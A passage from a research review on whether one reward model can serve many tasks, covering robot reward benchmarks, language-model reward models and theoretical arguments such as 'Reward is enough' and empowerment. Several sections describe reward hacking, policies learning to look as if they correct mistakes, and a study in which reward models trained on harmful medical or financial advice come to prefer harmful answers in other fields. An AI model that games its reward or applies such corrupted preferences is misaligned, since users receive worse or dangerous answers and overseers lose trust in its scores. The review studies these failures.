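*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader check with a benchmark of 15 simulated and 20 real two-armed tasks. Each task has three versions, one with a standard robot and setting, one with a different robot, and one in a different setting with new lighting, clutter and appearance. None of the paper's authors developed Robometer or RoboReward, though the first author's name also appears on the paper for Robo-Dopamine 2.0, another model in the comparison.

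Six of the eleven metrics are most relevant here. "Success above failure" is the share of pairs of successful and failed attempts in which the successful one gets the higher final score. "Right task" is the share of successful videos whose score rises more under the correct instruction than under any other task's instruction. "Small edits" is the share whose score rises more under the correct instruction than under all four edited versions, which change only the object, action, placement or a constraint. The last three metrics are rank correlations between the score and the true order of progress, multiplied by 100. One uses ordinary successful videos, one uses videos played forwards and then backwards, and one uses long tasks in which similar scenes recur.

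The other metrics measure how well a reward model names the current step, locates an error, responds to attempts at recovery, gives steady scores, and credits a step equally whatever order the robot works in.

Each cell lists the scores for the standard conditions, the new robot and the new setting, in that order. Flora is a reward model trained on graded partial outcomes, and GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

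| Metric | Robometer | RoboReward 8B | Flora | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success above failure | 81 / 85 / 79 | 31 / 32 / 27 | 90 / 92 / 90 | 90 / 90 / 89 |
| Right task | 82 / 80 / 91 | 29 / 40 / 28 | 82 / 82 / 92 | 70 / 74 / 76 |
| Small edits | 29 / 29 / 20 | 13 / 11 / 9 | 70 / 68 / 70 | 47 / 38 / 41 |
| Progress order | 86 / 87 / 81 | 83 / 80 / 83 | 94 / 93 / 93 | 99 / 99 / 97 |
| Forwards, then backwards | 89 / 90 / 86 | 43 / 44 / 42 | 83 / 85 / 81 | 96 / 96 / 92 |
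| Recurring scenes | 2 / −8 / −6 | 82 / 82 / 81 | 91 / 82 / 94 | 90 / 78 / 89 |

Changing the robot or the setting usually changed the averages only modestly. This is encouraging, but these models weren't trained on the benchmark's tasks, so the standard robot may not have been more familiar to them than the new one. RoboReward scored low partly because it rates videos on a five-point scale, so it often gives two videos the same rating, and the first three metrics count a tie as a failure.

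The averages also hide complete failures on individual tasks. With the new robot in simulation, Robometer scored 100 on the "right task" metric for eight of 13 tasks and 0 for three: filling a pen holder, hanging mugs and inserting tubes. It had scored 67 for hanging mugs with the standard robot. Its progress-order scores for those three tasks with the new robot were still all above 90. Its output rose smoothly as the robot hung the mugs, but it rose even more when Robometer was given the instruction for another task.

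Small edits to the instruction are even harder to detect. When Liu and colleagues changed only the object in the instruction, Robometer scored the correct version higher 54% of the time. That is barely better than guessing, as in Luo and colleagues' drawer results, so training an agent on such a reward would do little to teach it to pick the right object.

RoboValue scores reward models on recorded videos but does not train robots with them. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. A low score therefore suggests that policies trained on the model will do poorly, but the drawer experiment shows that a good score does not guarantee they will succeed.

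### Real progress or elapsed time?

Labelling frame t of a T-frame demonstration as t/T teaches a network that progress happens at a constant rate. If a robot spends the first half of a demonstration looking for a cup, the label reaches 0.5 before the robot touches anything. In their July 2026 survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that real progress comes in jumps and plateaus. They warn that tests made only of smooth, successful demonstrations cannot show whether a model recognises progress or just tracks the passage of time, as the reward networks for video games appeared to do.

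Robometer's own results support this warning. Scores from a version trained only on progress labels had a correlation of 0.93 with frame order in successful videos, about the same as the full model's 0.94. But that version's Kendall's τ for ordering failures and successes was only 0.31, less than half the full model's. How steadily a score rises during a success is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave during a failure.

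RoboValue's reversed videos test whether a reward tracks progress or just elapsed time. A score that only rises with time gets 100 for progress order and 0 on the forwards-then-backwards metric, which averages the two halves. TOPReward's reward is the probability that an unmodified vision-language model assigns to "true" when prompted about whether the task is complete. Its larger version scored 94 for progress order and 25 on the forwards-then-backwards metric. If the forward half also scored 94, the backward half must have scored about −43, so the reward tended to keep rising while the robot undid its work. Robometer, which had trained on reversed videos, scored 89.

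Robometer's near-zero result on recurring scenes is a different problem. When a robot packs several similar objects, the first and second picks can look almost identical, so the model has to remember what the robot has already done. Robometer receives only a sample of earlier frames, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its memory of important past events. RoboReward's 82 may not reflect better memory, because a score that simply rose with time would get 100 on this metric. Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol did well both here and on the reversed videos, which is much stronger evidence that they track progress.

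Every model still scores mistakes and corrections poorly. If a robot drops a cup, tries to pick it up and fails, the score should fall, rise during the attempt and then fall again. Liu and colleagues tested models on this case, along with successful recoveries and uncorrected errors. Random scores would pass about 17% of the time. Robometer passed 25% and the best model, Robo-Dopamine 2.0, passed 39%, even though it had a demonstration of each task. Some models raised the score as soon as the robot tried to correct its mistake and kept it high when the correction failed. An agent trained on such a reward might learn to appear to correct mistakes without actually correcting them.

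### Dense rewards for long tasks

Per-frame scores matter most in long tasks, where a robot may never reach the end by chance. *ARM* (2026) argues that sparse rewards, which arrive only at the end of an attempt, often fail to train robots on these tasks. It also argues that existing methods using dense rewards, which arrive throughout an attempt, depend on very precise progress estimates that are hard to obtain.

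*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built dense rewards from expert videos and used them to train agents from scratch on 14 simulated tasks. On several of the challenging tasks, the learned rewards matched or beat hand-made dense rewards. But the method also needed a detector for unfamiliar situations and a separate component to regulate grasping, partly to stop agents from exploiting the reward. *DenseReward* (2026) instead adds artificial failures to the training data. Its average error in predicting progress was 0.081, compared with 0.289 for a general 4-billion-parameter vision-language model.

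*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two general models. A language model receives the instruction and a map of the rooms and objects, and splits the task into subgoals. A vision-language model then uses the robot's camera to estimate progress through the subgoals. The reward is the increase in the highest progress estimate so far, similar to the record of greatest distance that worked for Lidayan and colleagues in Mountain Car.

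One false estimate can ruin this reward. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the robot earns 0.8 for the mistaken jump and then nothing until real progress passes 0.9. The researchers therefore discarded any estimate much higher than the median of its neighbours. They also found it too slow to consult the vision-language model at every training step, so they used its scores only for the first 200,000 of up to 50 million steps, to train the network that predicts future reward. After that, the robot trained on a sparse signal for completing the task and a small bonus for choosing its actions confidently.

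On two kinds of task absent from the policy's original training, this method succeeded 67.4% and 90.1% of the time, compared with 66.3% and 79.7% for an earlier method that used only the sparse signal. The confidence bonus alone raised the second figure to 89.7%, so the progress scores added little to the success rate there. They more clearly helped by shortening routes on some tasks. The general models supplied guidance, but the simulator still determined success by reporting whether the robot had finished.

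### A general writer of specific rewards

Instead of training one network to score everything, researchers can have a language model write a new reward function for each task. For opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, it might write

r = −(distance from hand to handle) + 5 × (distance the middle drawer is open).

With both distances in metres, a hand 0.4 m from the handle of a closed drawer earns a reward of −0.4, and a hand on the handle with the drawer 0.2 m open earns 1. Opening the upper drawer adds nothing to the second term because the simulator tracks each drawer separately, whereas Robometer has to identify from pixels which drawer is open.

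Eureka (2023) also revises its rewards. A language model writes reward programs, agents train on them, and the language model uses the training results to write improved versions. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes related systems. Text2Reward and Language2Rewards turn a written task description into code, while Code as Reward starts from a visual description. In ELEMENTAL (2025), a vision-language model writes the features, and inverse reinforcement learning combines them. Yong and colleagues' 2026 method is a compromise in which the language model writes subgoals for each task and a general vision-language model judges them from images.

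In these systems, a general language model writes a reward specific to each task, much as Guo and colleagues' agent learned a rule for producing a reward for each new task. Unlike a lookup table, the language model can write a reward for a task that nobody has prepared for. People can also read and correct the reward code.

Generated reward code needs access to the state, which can be difficult to get. A simulator can provide the position of every drawer, but in an ordinary kitchen someone has to build a system that measures it. The code also can't account for anything that has no variable. A reward for pouring might measure how full the glass is but not whether there is water on the table. The survey therefore considers generated code most practical in simulators and in rooms with suitable sensors, a narrower range than a camera-based reward model can attempt.

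### Is training for each domain still needed?

Liang and colleagues tested how much extra training improves Robometer, using about 11,000 robot successes and failures. Without training on this collection, Robometer ordered attempts with a Kendall's τ of 0.436. The vision-language model on which Robometer is based reached only 0.102 even after training on the collection, so Robometer's general training helped more than the collection alone. Training Robometer on the collection raised its score to 0.802. Training only a small set of added weights, which needs just one graphics processor, raised it to 0.786.

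Adapting a reward model to even one demonstration per task can help. In RoboValue, ProcVLM ranked success above failure 62% of the time without examples and 83% after this adaptation. Its score for small edits rose from 14 to 51. Part of both gains depended on where the demonstration was recorded. In the new setting, the adapted model scored 72% and 39, still well above the unadapted model.

Demonstrations can also make a reward model less general. The larger Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model, which receives a demonstration as a reference, ranked success above failure 86% of the time but scored below 1 on the "right task" metric. When the instruction changed but the demonstration didn't, the score it gave usually stayed exactly the same. This isn't a problem if every task has its own demonstration, but then the instruction no longer specifies the goal, and someone has to record a new video for each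 task.

The need for domain training may shrink as general models improve. Without demonstrations of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol outscored Robometer on most of RoboValue's metrics, and Flora handled small edits far better than either. For now, a general reward model is a reasonable starting point when a task is visually distinct and a rough signal of success is enough. Developers still need examples from the domain when success depends on choosing between similar objects, remembering earlier steps or noticing a failed correction, at least to check whether the model scores likely mistakes too highly.

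## Can one reward model judge every kind of language-model output?

A reward model for robots has to connect a sentence with what a camera shows, but a language model's task and attempt are both text, so one network can take in a poem, a proof or medical advice in the same format. Here, a "universal" reward model is one that transfers across tasks, correctly scoring answers to any prompt.

A single reward model can misjudge quality that people agree on, for example by scoring a wrong sum above a right one. A better model would avoid this error. There may also be no single right score. If one reader wants two lines and another wants a page, even a better model can't judge length correctly without knowing who is asking.

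### Learning scores from pairs of answers

Developers usually start with people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. They take a pretrained language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y, and fit these numbers to the choices using the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

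This is the formula Tien and colleagues used for robots, rewritten in terms of the difference between the scores. If two answers score 2 and 0.5, the predicted probability that a person picks the first is 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In this example, this loss is 0.20 if the person picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.70 if they picked the other.

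Now suppose that 82 of 100 people prefer a short answer and 18 prefer a long one. The best-fitting difference in scores is again 1.5. It would also be 1.5 if all 100 people preferred the short answer but 18 clicked the wrong button. The scores don't distinguish differences in taste from mistakes, and a language model trained to maximise them will give everyone the short answer.

The training loss also doesn't account for the strength of each preference, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-Distiller*. They trained a small reward model on pairs labelled by GPT-4o and tested it on RM-Bench, which measures whether a model can judge answers by content rather than style. It got 91.9% of the easy comparisons right but only 13.6% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. They then had GPT-4o improve each rejected answer with as few changes as possible, and trained the reward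 model to predict the size of the improvement as well as its direction. With these and other changes, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose to 32.2%. But when they started from an existing set of labelled pairs, ordinary Bradley–Terry training reached 43.2% and their method 42.0%, so the data seem to have mattered more than the loss.

### Writing a critique before scoring

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Given a solution to a problem, it might check the algebra line by line and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The reward is

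r = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)),

usually averaged over several critiques. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared generative reward models with ones that output a number directly, and judging whole solutions with judging each step, in 14 domains including law and health. In mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, step-by-step judging helped the models that output a number directly. Across the 14 domains this advantage disappeared, and the generative model that judged whole solutions was the most reliable. That model also did well on science, medical and law exams that were not in its training data.

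A model that judges solutions step by step is more likely to reject a correct solution the longer it is. If the model accepts each correct step 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept 82% of correct 10-step solutions but only 36% of correct 50-step ones. It will also tend to reject solutions that go wrong and then recover. In the mathematics benchmark, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer.

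The researchers also trained a separate reward model for each domain. Among models that output a number directly, the single-domain models did much worse than one trained on all 14 domains, though part of the gap is probably due to their smaller training sets. Training generative models on a single domain made them only slightly worse, and in some domains better. So a reward model does not need to specialise in a subject to judge it well, at least when each question has one known answer. The generative model was reliable but slow, taking 0.057 seconds per solution, over a hundred times as long as a model that outputs a number directly.

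### Comparing answers with a reference

It is easier to judge an answer when the correct one is available. A simple program can compare two numbers, but many exam answers are phrases or paragraphs. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters to compare answers with reference answers in mathematics and many other subjects. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), they estimate that rules can check the answers to only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions and 45.4% of questions from a mixture of subjects.

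The reward model was trained to reproduce the verdicts of a model ten times its size, which had compared 160,000 answers with expert-written references. This required no further human labelling. Two large language models from different companies agreed closely on such verdicts, which suggests that the comparison is not very subjective.

A 7-billion-parameter language model trained on this reward outscored the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct by 8.6%, and the benefits extended to seven benchmarks unlike the training data. The comparison overstates the reward model's contribution because the larger language model was not trained on these exams. In the 2025 version, training with a simple matching rule was enough to beat the larger model, by 57.2% to 47.4% in mathematics and by 24.2% to 22.6% in the other subjects.

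The reward model's ability to compare an answer with a reference answer transfers between subjects, but the reference answer still specifies the task. A person or another language model has to supply one for every training question, which is possible for a chemistry exam but makes little sense for a letter of condolence.

### Training on chat, testing on mathematics

A reward model with no access to reference answers can still improve a language model's mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the reward separately. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available Bradley–Terry reward model. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

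| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat prompts with the reward model improved mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics with the answer checker, and improved conversation far more. This is encouraging for a developer who wants one reward for everything.

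It is weaker evidence that the reward model judges mathematics or code well. The answer checker raised the code score by 24 points even though the mathematics prompts included almost no programming, so much of the gain seems not to depend on exactly what the reward measures. The checker still led slightly on the hardest competition problems, 14.3% to 11.7%. Another language model graded the conversations, and its preferences may resemble the reward model's, but the gap in conversation persisted when the grading discounted length and formatting.

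### Testing reward models where they disagree

The reward model that worked so well for Yin and colleagues came last in another comparison. Most benchmarks use a fixed set of labelled answers. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), for example, a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead searched a large pool of unlabelled answers for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. They rescaled each model's scores to lie between 0 and 1 and looked for the largest values of

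|[s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)]|.

If model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.2, and model B scores them 0.3 and 0.8, their disagreement is |0.7 − (−0.5)| = 1.2. Ten reward models make 45 pairs, and the researchers took the ten largest disagreements from each pair. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided which answer was better in each of the 450 cases.

The resulting order differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B only 24.9%. In nearly every selected case one reward model is right and the other is wrong, so the ten figures average 50% and can't be read as ordinary accuracy rates. The judge sided against the last-place model in most of its sharpest disagreements with other models, but that model could still be right about the great majority of answers.

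Three researchers judged 200 of the cases, and their majority vote matched Claude's verdict 94.5% of the time. Most of these errors therefore seem to involve differences in quality that people agree on, although a majority vote doesn't show whether one of the three disagreed. At least one published case looks more like a matter of taste. The prompt asked what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explained that lemming mass suicide is a myth, and the judge preferred the fuller one.

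### Unfamiliar prompts and missing labels

A language model trained on a reward model's scores may learn to write answers that score highly without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. Most tests of defences against it have used prompts similar to those in the reward model's training data. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took prompts from a different dataset and measured the answers' quality with a larger reward model trained on that dataset.

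Two existing defences proved unreliable. GRM, which keeps training the reward model to generate text, worked when a language model trained on its scores. But when the researchers instead generated up to 405 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, quality fell as the number of answers grew. ODIN, which scores length separately from quality, did slightly better at choosing among answers, but quality declined when a language model trained on its scores.

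Zhang and colleagues' method gives one network two outputs, one that learns from pairwise choices and one that learns separate ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Quality rose in both tests. The output trained on pairs worked about as well alone as with the ratings, so learning the ratings apparently improved the part of the network that both outputs share. The language model was small and the measure of quality was itself a reward model, so people's judgements are needed to confirm the result.

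A new domain may have plenty of text but no preference labels. For this case, Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method called DIAL. The reward model learns from labelled text in a source domain while a second output, the critic, learns to distinguish source text from target text. The rest of the network learns to represent the two so similarly that the critic fails. They prove a bound of the form

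target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W.

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one collection of texts would have to move to match the other. K limits how quickly the score can change between nearby texts.

DIAL worked well when the target was the same material in another language. On legal questions translated into Korean, it raised accuracy from 60% to 68%, close to the 69% of a reward model trained on Korean labels. It worked much less well for transfer from short fragments of argument to long student essays. The correlation with the essays' real scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, but training on essay scores gave 0.86. A translated answer is good for the same reasons as the original, but an essay also has to be coherent over several pages. Labels on fragments contain little information about that, and matching the two kinds of text more closely doesn't add it.

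### Merging specialist judges

When every domain does have labels, training on all of them together can cause interference, because the domains share the same weights and an update that reduces the error in one can increase it in another. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured this in a generative reward model. Training on mathematics raised the model's accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 96.4%, but adding code data lowered it to 94.0%, and adding safety data lowered it to 92.6%. Accuracy on safety fell from 71.9% to 68.0% before the safety data were added, then rose to 82.2%.

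They therefore trained three specialist judges separately and merged them. The general model writes a critique, and the specialist for that domain evaluates every token, which is a word or part of a word. The training signal is

log q(token) − log p(token),

where q is the specialist's probability for the token and p is the general model's. If q is 0.6 and p is 0.3, the signal is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the general model becomes more likely to write that token. Unlike a reward for the final verdict, this shows which parts of a critique went wrong.

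The merged judge beat ordinary mixed training by a relative 4.60–5.55% on average across eight benchmarks, and it beat the specialists in some domains. One network can evidently make several kinds of judgement with little loss. But the merged judge learned each kind from a specialist trained on labelled data from that domain, so the method still needs domain data.

### How a harmful preference spreads

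A reward model can also apply a preference in domains where nobody intended it to. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, teaching them to score the harmful answer in each pair above the sound one. They repeated this with financial advice. One of the models was again Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was originally trained on 26 million preference pairs.

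Before this training, that model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 test pairs. After the medical training, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs from seven other fields, including law, careers and home safety. After the financial training, it did so in 97% of pairs from the seven fields outside finance. The effect varied by field, with medical training reversing only 55% of judgements about relationships. Different language models wrote the training and test pairs, so the reward model had probably not just learned to recognise one language model's style.

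As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same model to favour the politer of two sound medical answers. The model then scored harmful advice higher in 9.5% of test pairs. So narrow training did some damage by itself, but most of the reversal came from the harmful content.

The reward is higher when the network's representation of an answer more closely matches a fixed direction. Harmful training made harmful answers from every field match that direction more closely than sound ones did. This suggests that the network represents bad medical advice and bad legal advice in similar ways. A universal reward model would need this similarity, but it also lets an error in one field spread to the rest.

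The language model underlying the reward model was less vulnerable than the reward model itself. After training on the same pairs with DPO, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model, it favoured the harmful answer in 67–71% of test pairs, up from 25%. The reward models' preference for harm also spread less to open-ended questions, such as what someone would do as ruler of the world. On these questions, they favoured the harmful answer 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training.

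A standard benchmark would barely have revealed the change. The model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after financial training and to 78.5 after medical training, but both versions still outscored the other, unmodified reward model. Developers often download reward models and use them unchanged, so such a fault could spread to many language models. People largely agree that dangerous advice is worse than sound advice, so the fault is an error in judging quality rather than a difference in taste.

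### Preferences stated in the prompt

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adjust their scores when users ask for different things. Each of the 1,097 items contains four answers to one question, written in different styles, and, for each answer, a prompt that it suits best. In an item on armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also comes in two paraphrases.

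Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best picked the matching answer out of four only 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had lost most of its disagreements in Luo and colleagues' comparison, was among the stronger models here, at 46.6%. A model's rank on one benchmark is evidently a poor predictor of its rank on another.

Accuracy also depended on the scoring method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, chose correctly 20% of the time when it rated the answers one by one and 37% when it judged them as a list. The 20% is below chance, presumably because a tie for first place counts as a failure.

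Differing tastes don't explain these low scores, because each prompt describes what the person wants and the reward models still misjudged the answers. Some labels may be wrong, since language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, although two other models reviewed them and the researchers inspected a fifth of the items by hand.

RewardBench 2 includes questions with several right answers, any of which should satisfy the same person. To do well on these, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. For a question asking for a prime number below 10, a reward model would pass if it scored "7" at 3, "2" at 2.8 and "9" at 0. It would fail if it scored "2" at 1, because the right answers would then be 2 points apart and "2" would be only 1 point above "9". A language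 model trained on the failing scores would learn to answer "7" every time.

### Preferences that nobody states

Often the prompt does not reveal what the person wants, and a reward model has to guess from what other people chose. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied what these guesses rely on. They trained the same reward model 25 times, each time leaving out a different group of users, and calculated for every pair of answers

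memorisation = P(correct when trained on the pair) − P(correct when the pair was left out).

If the model gives a person's choice a probability of 0.9 after training on it and 0.3 otherwise, the memorisation is 0.6. A value near zero can mean that the model predicts the choice well in both cases or poorly in both, so the researchers also looked at the two probabilities separately.

The model easily judged pairs in which the person chose a long answer that did what they asked, whether or not it had trained on them. It tended to get very short answers and refusals right only by memorising them. In one of the two datasets, which contained answers from 21 chatbots, it had also learned to recognise the chatbots people usually liked and to score their style highly. These shortcuts fail when a one-word answer is better or when a popular chatbot gets something wrong. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend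 testing reward models on users and chatbots that are absent from the training data, since a model could use the same shortcuts to score well on familiar ones.

The model did only moderately well on answers that took sides on controversial political topics, even after training on the same pairs. The researchers tentatively suggest that users preferred different answers because their own views differed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if half the users prefer each answer and nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two groups, the best-fitting scores are equal and the model can do no better than chance. More choices from the same population would only confirm the even split. To do better, the reward model would need information about the person asking.

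## Do general arguments rule a universal reward in or out?

Tests of existing reward models can't show whether a better one would work everywhere. Some researchers have instead argued from general principles that one reward is enough, and others that no single reward could be. Their arguments concern different meanings of "universal".

### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that maximising even a simple reward in a rich environment could produce general intelligence. Its premises are that success in such an environment requires many abilities, almost whatever the reward is, and that a powerful enough learner will acquire any ability that keeps raising its reward.

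"Reward is enough" gives the example of a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected. To collect as many as possible, an agent might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and set up a company. The paper's evidence includes AlphaZero, a program that received 1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go, and a different set of abilities in chess.

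If almost any reward would produce intelligence, there is no need for a universal one, although *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) describes this programme as a quest for a universal reward function. The reward still determines what the agent does with its abilities, and an agent that learned chemistry and negotiation to get pebbles would go on using them to get pebbles. The thesis is about where abilities come from, so it doesn't directly support any of the three kinds of transfer. Even AlphaZero's reward, "1 for winning", is universal only in its wording, because a program needs the separate rules of Go and chess to work out who has won each game.

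Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objects that the thesis is almost too vague to mean anything and that Silver and colleagues repeatedly assert it without specific evidence. AlphaZero is specific evidence, though they admit that such examples are far narrower than natural environments. They also offer no guarantee of how quickly an agent would learn.

Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, argues that the thesis that reward is enough is trivially true if it means that evolution produced intelligence by maximising reproductive success, but mostly false if it means that one reward signal trains a whole brain during a lifetime. Byrnes's example is a songbird learning to sing. Rewarding good singing would make practice least rewarding for the birds that need it most, while rewarding bad singing would make the bird practise but learn to sing badly. Rewarding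 improvement would also fail, because a slow learner would get too little reward to keep practising. According to Byrnes, songbirds instead evolved separate signals, one for the circuits that control the song and another for those that choose between practising and foraging.

A defender of the thesis could call the whole bird a single, sophisticated reinforcement learner. Byrnes accepts that this would rescue the thesis but doubts that Silver and colleagues meant this.

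Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to representing reward as a single number. Suppose a kitchen robot's work scores 3 for cleanliness and −2 for noise, for a total of 1. If the family starts to care twice as much about noise, the new total is −1, but the robot can work that out only if it recorded both scores rather than just the total. This favours keeping the parts of a reward separate, so that people can combine them differently when they transfer it to a new task.

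### One reward in many environments

Another argument for a universal reward is that the environment can determine which skills an agent learns. A rat that gets food by pulling a knob learns to pull knobs, and a rat that finds food outside a maze learns to escape mazes, though both are rewarded for eating.

Bendersky and Santos (2006), in *Learning From The Environment With A Universal Reinforcement Function*, tested this idea on a simulated robot. The robot received a reward of 100 for getting close to a light, −1 for being too far away and 0 otherwise. They used the same learning algorithm and settings in three environments. The robot learned to go around obstacles in the first, to find a hole in a wall in the second and to follow a corridor in the third, although it was not directly rewarded for any of these skills. The Avalon benchmark (2022) also uses the same reward in different environments.

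The experiment supports transfer across dynamics, but it doesn't show that one reward can define many goals, because the goal was always to reach the light. Someone could teach a robot to fold shirts by switching on a light whenever it folded one properly, but that person would have to judge the folding. That judgement is a task reward, so one is still needed, even though it is now part of the environment.

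Bendersky and Santos also extracted a separate reward for each skill. Among obstacles, for example, the extracted reward is zero until the robot leaves the obstacle area, when it equals Q*(s, a), the best return available in the original task after the step that took the robot out. They prove that the best behaviour among the obstacles stays the same. If γ is 0.9, an exit from which the robot reaches the light one step later gives a reward of 90, and an exit five steps from the light gives 59. These values depend on where the light was in the original task. If the light moves to the other side, the extracted reward still favours the old exit, while the original reward remains correct.

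### Seeking knowledge or control

An agent that seeks only knowledge needs no task reward. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, designed an agent whose only aim is to explore its world fully. It starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works and a prior probability for each. One version, which *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) sets out, gives a sequence of observations x the utility

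u(x) = −log ξ(x),

where ξ(x) is the probability of x when the agent averages over its hypotheses. Suppose the world is deterministic, and hypotheses with half the total probability predict a red light while the rest predict a blue one. Whichever light comes on, the agent gains log₂ 2 = 1 bit and can discard half of the probability.

A reward for gaining knowledge looks like a general-purpose intrinsic reward because it doesn't refer to anything specific to one environment. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of agents with this kind of reward, calls knowledge an objective quantity once someone has chosen the hypotheses and the prior. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau adds that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows about anything it plants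 in the environment.

Orseau proves that, for certain ways of weighting the future, the agent eventually behaves optimally by its own measure. But this agent works only in deterministic worlds. In a world with randomness, noise could hold its attention forever, as the television did with Burda and colleagues' curious agent. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter design a version that doesn't treat noise as information, and prove that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

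These are strong results about learning, but a robot rewarded only for learning could know everything about a kitchen and still have no reason to wash the dishes. Silver and colleagues similarly reject surprise minimisation as a sufficient principle, because nobody could direct the resulting agent towards many different goals. The most general knowledge-seeking agent also considers every computable environment, which no real computer could do.

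Empowerment measures an agent's control over its future. It is the maximum mutual information between the agent's next k actions and the resulting state, over all ways of choosing those actions. If the outcome of every action is predictable, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in k steps. An agent on open floor that can move in four directions or stay put has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. An agent with no room to move has zero empowerment. Maximizing empowerment therefore leads an agent to states from which it can reach many others, which is useful for many tasks.

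Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, connect this idea to AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans for the most reward across all computable environments. They start from Self-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by learning to predict its own actions. Its formula can include a penalty for the difference between its predicted policy ζ and the optimal policy π*. They show that, summed over the next k steps,

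variational empowerment = mutual information − D(π* ‖ ζ),

where D measures that difference. As Self-AIXI learns, D tends to zero, and they conclude that the agent maximises empowerment.

The equation supports a weaker conclusion. When D reaches zero, variational empowerment equals the mutual information, which may still be small. If the task reward is inside the cupboard, an optimal agent goes in and stays there with no control over anything. "Universal" here describes the range of environments such an agent could handle, and someone must still supply a task reward in each. Hayashi and Takahashi themselves warn that a drive for control could conflict with human interests.

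### A door that locks behind the agent

One argument against a general-purpose intrinsic reward is based on traps, which are actions that cause a permanent loss. Any reward that encourages exploration will sometimes lead an agent to try an action whose result it can't predict, and in some possible environment that action is a trap. No exploratory reward can therefore help in every environment.

Suppose an agent has a lever that pays 1 per step, and there is a door it has never opened. In one world, the next room pays 2 per step. In the other, the door locks behind the agent and the next room pays nothing. Opening the door takes one step, and γ is 0.99. The returns are:

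| Choice | Good room | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 198 | 0 |
| Keep pulling the lever | 100 | 100 |

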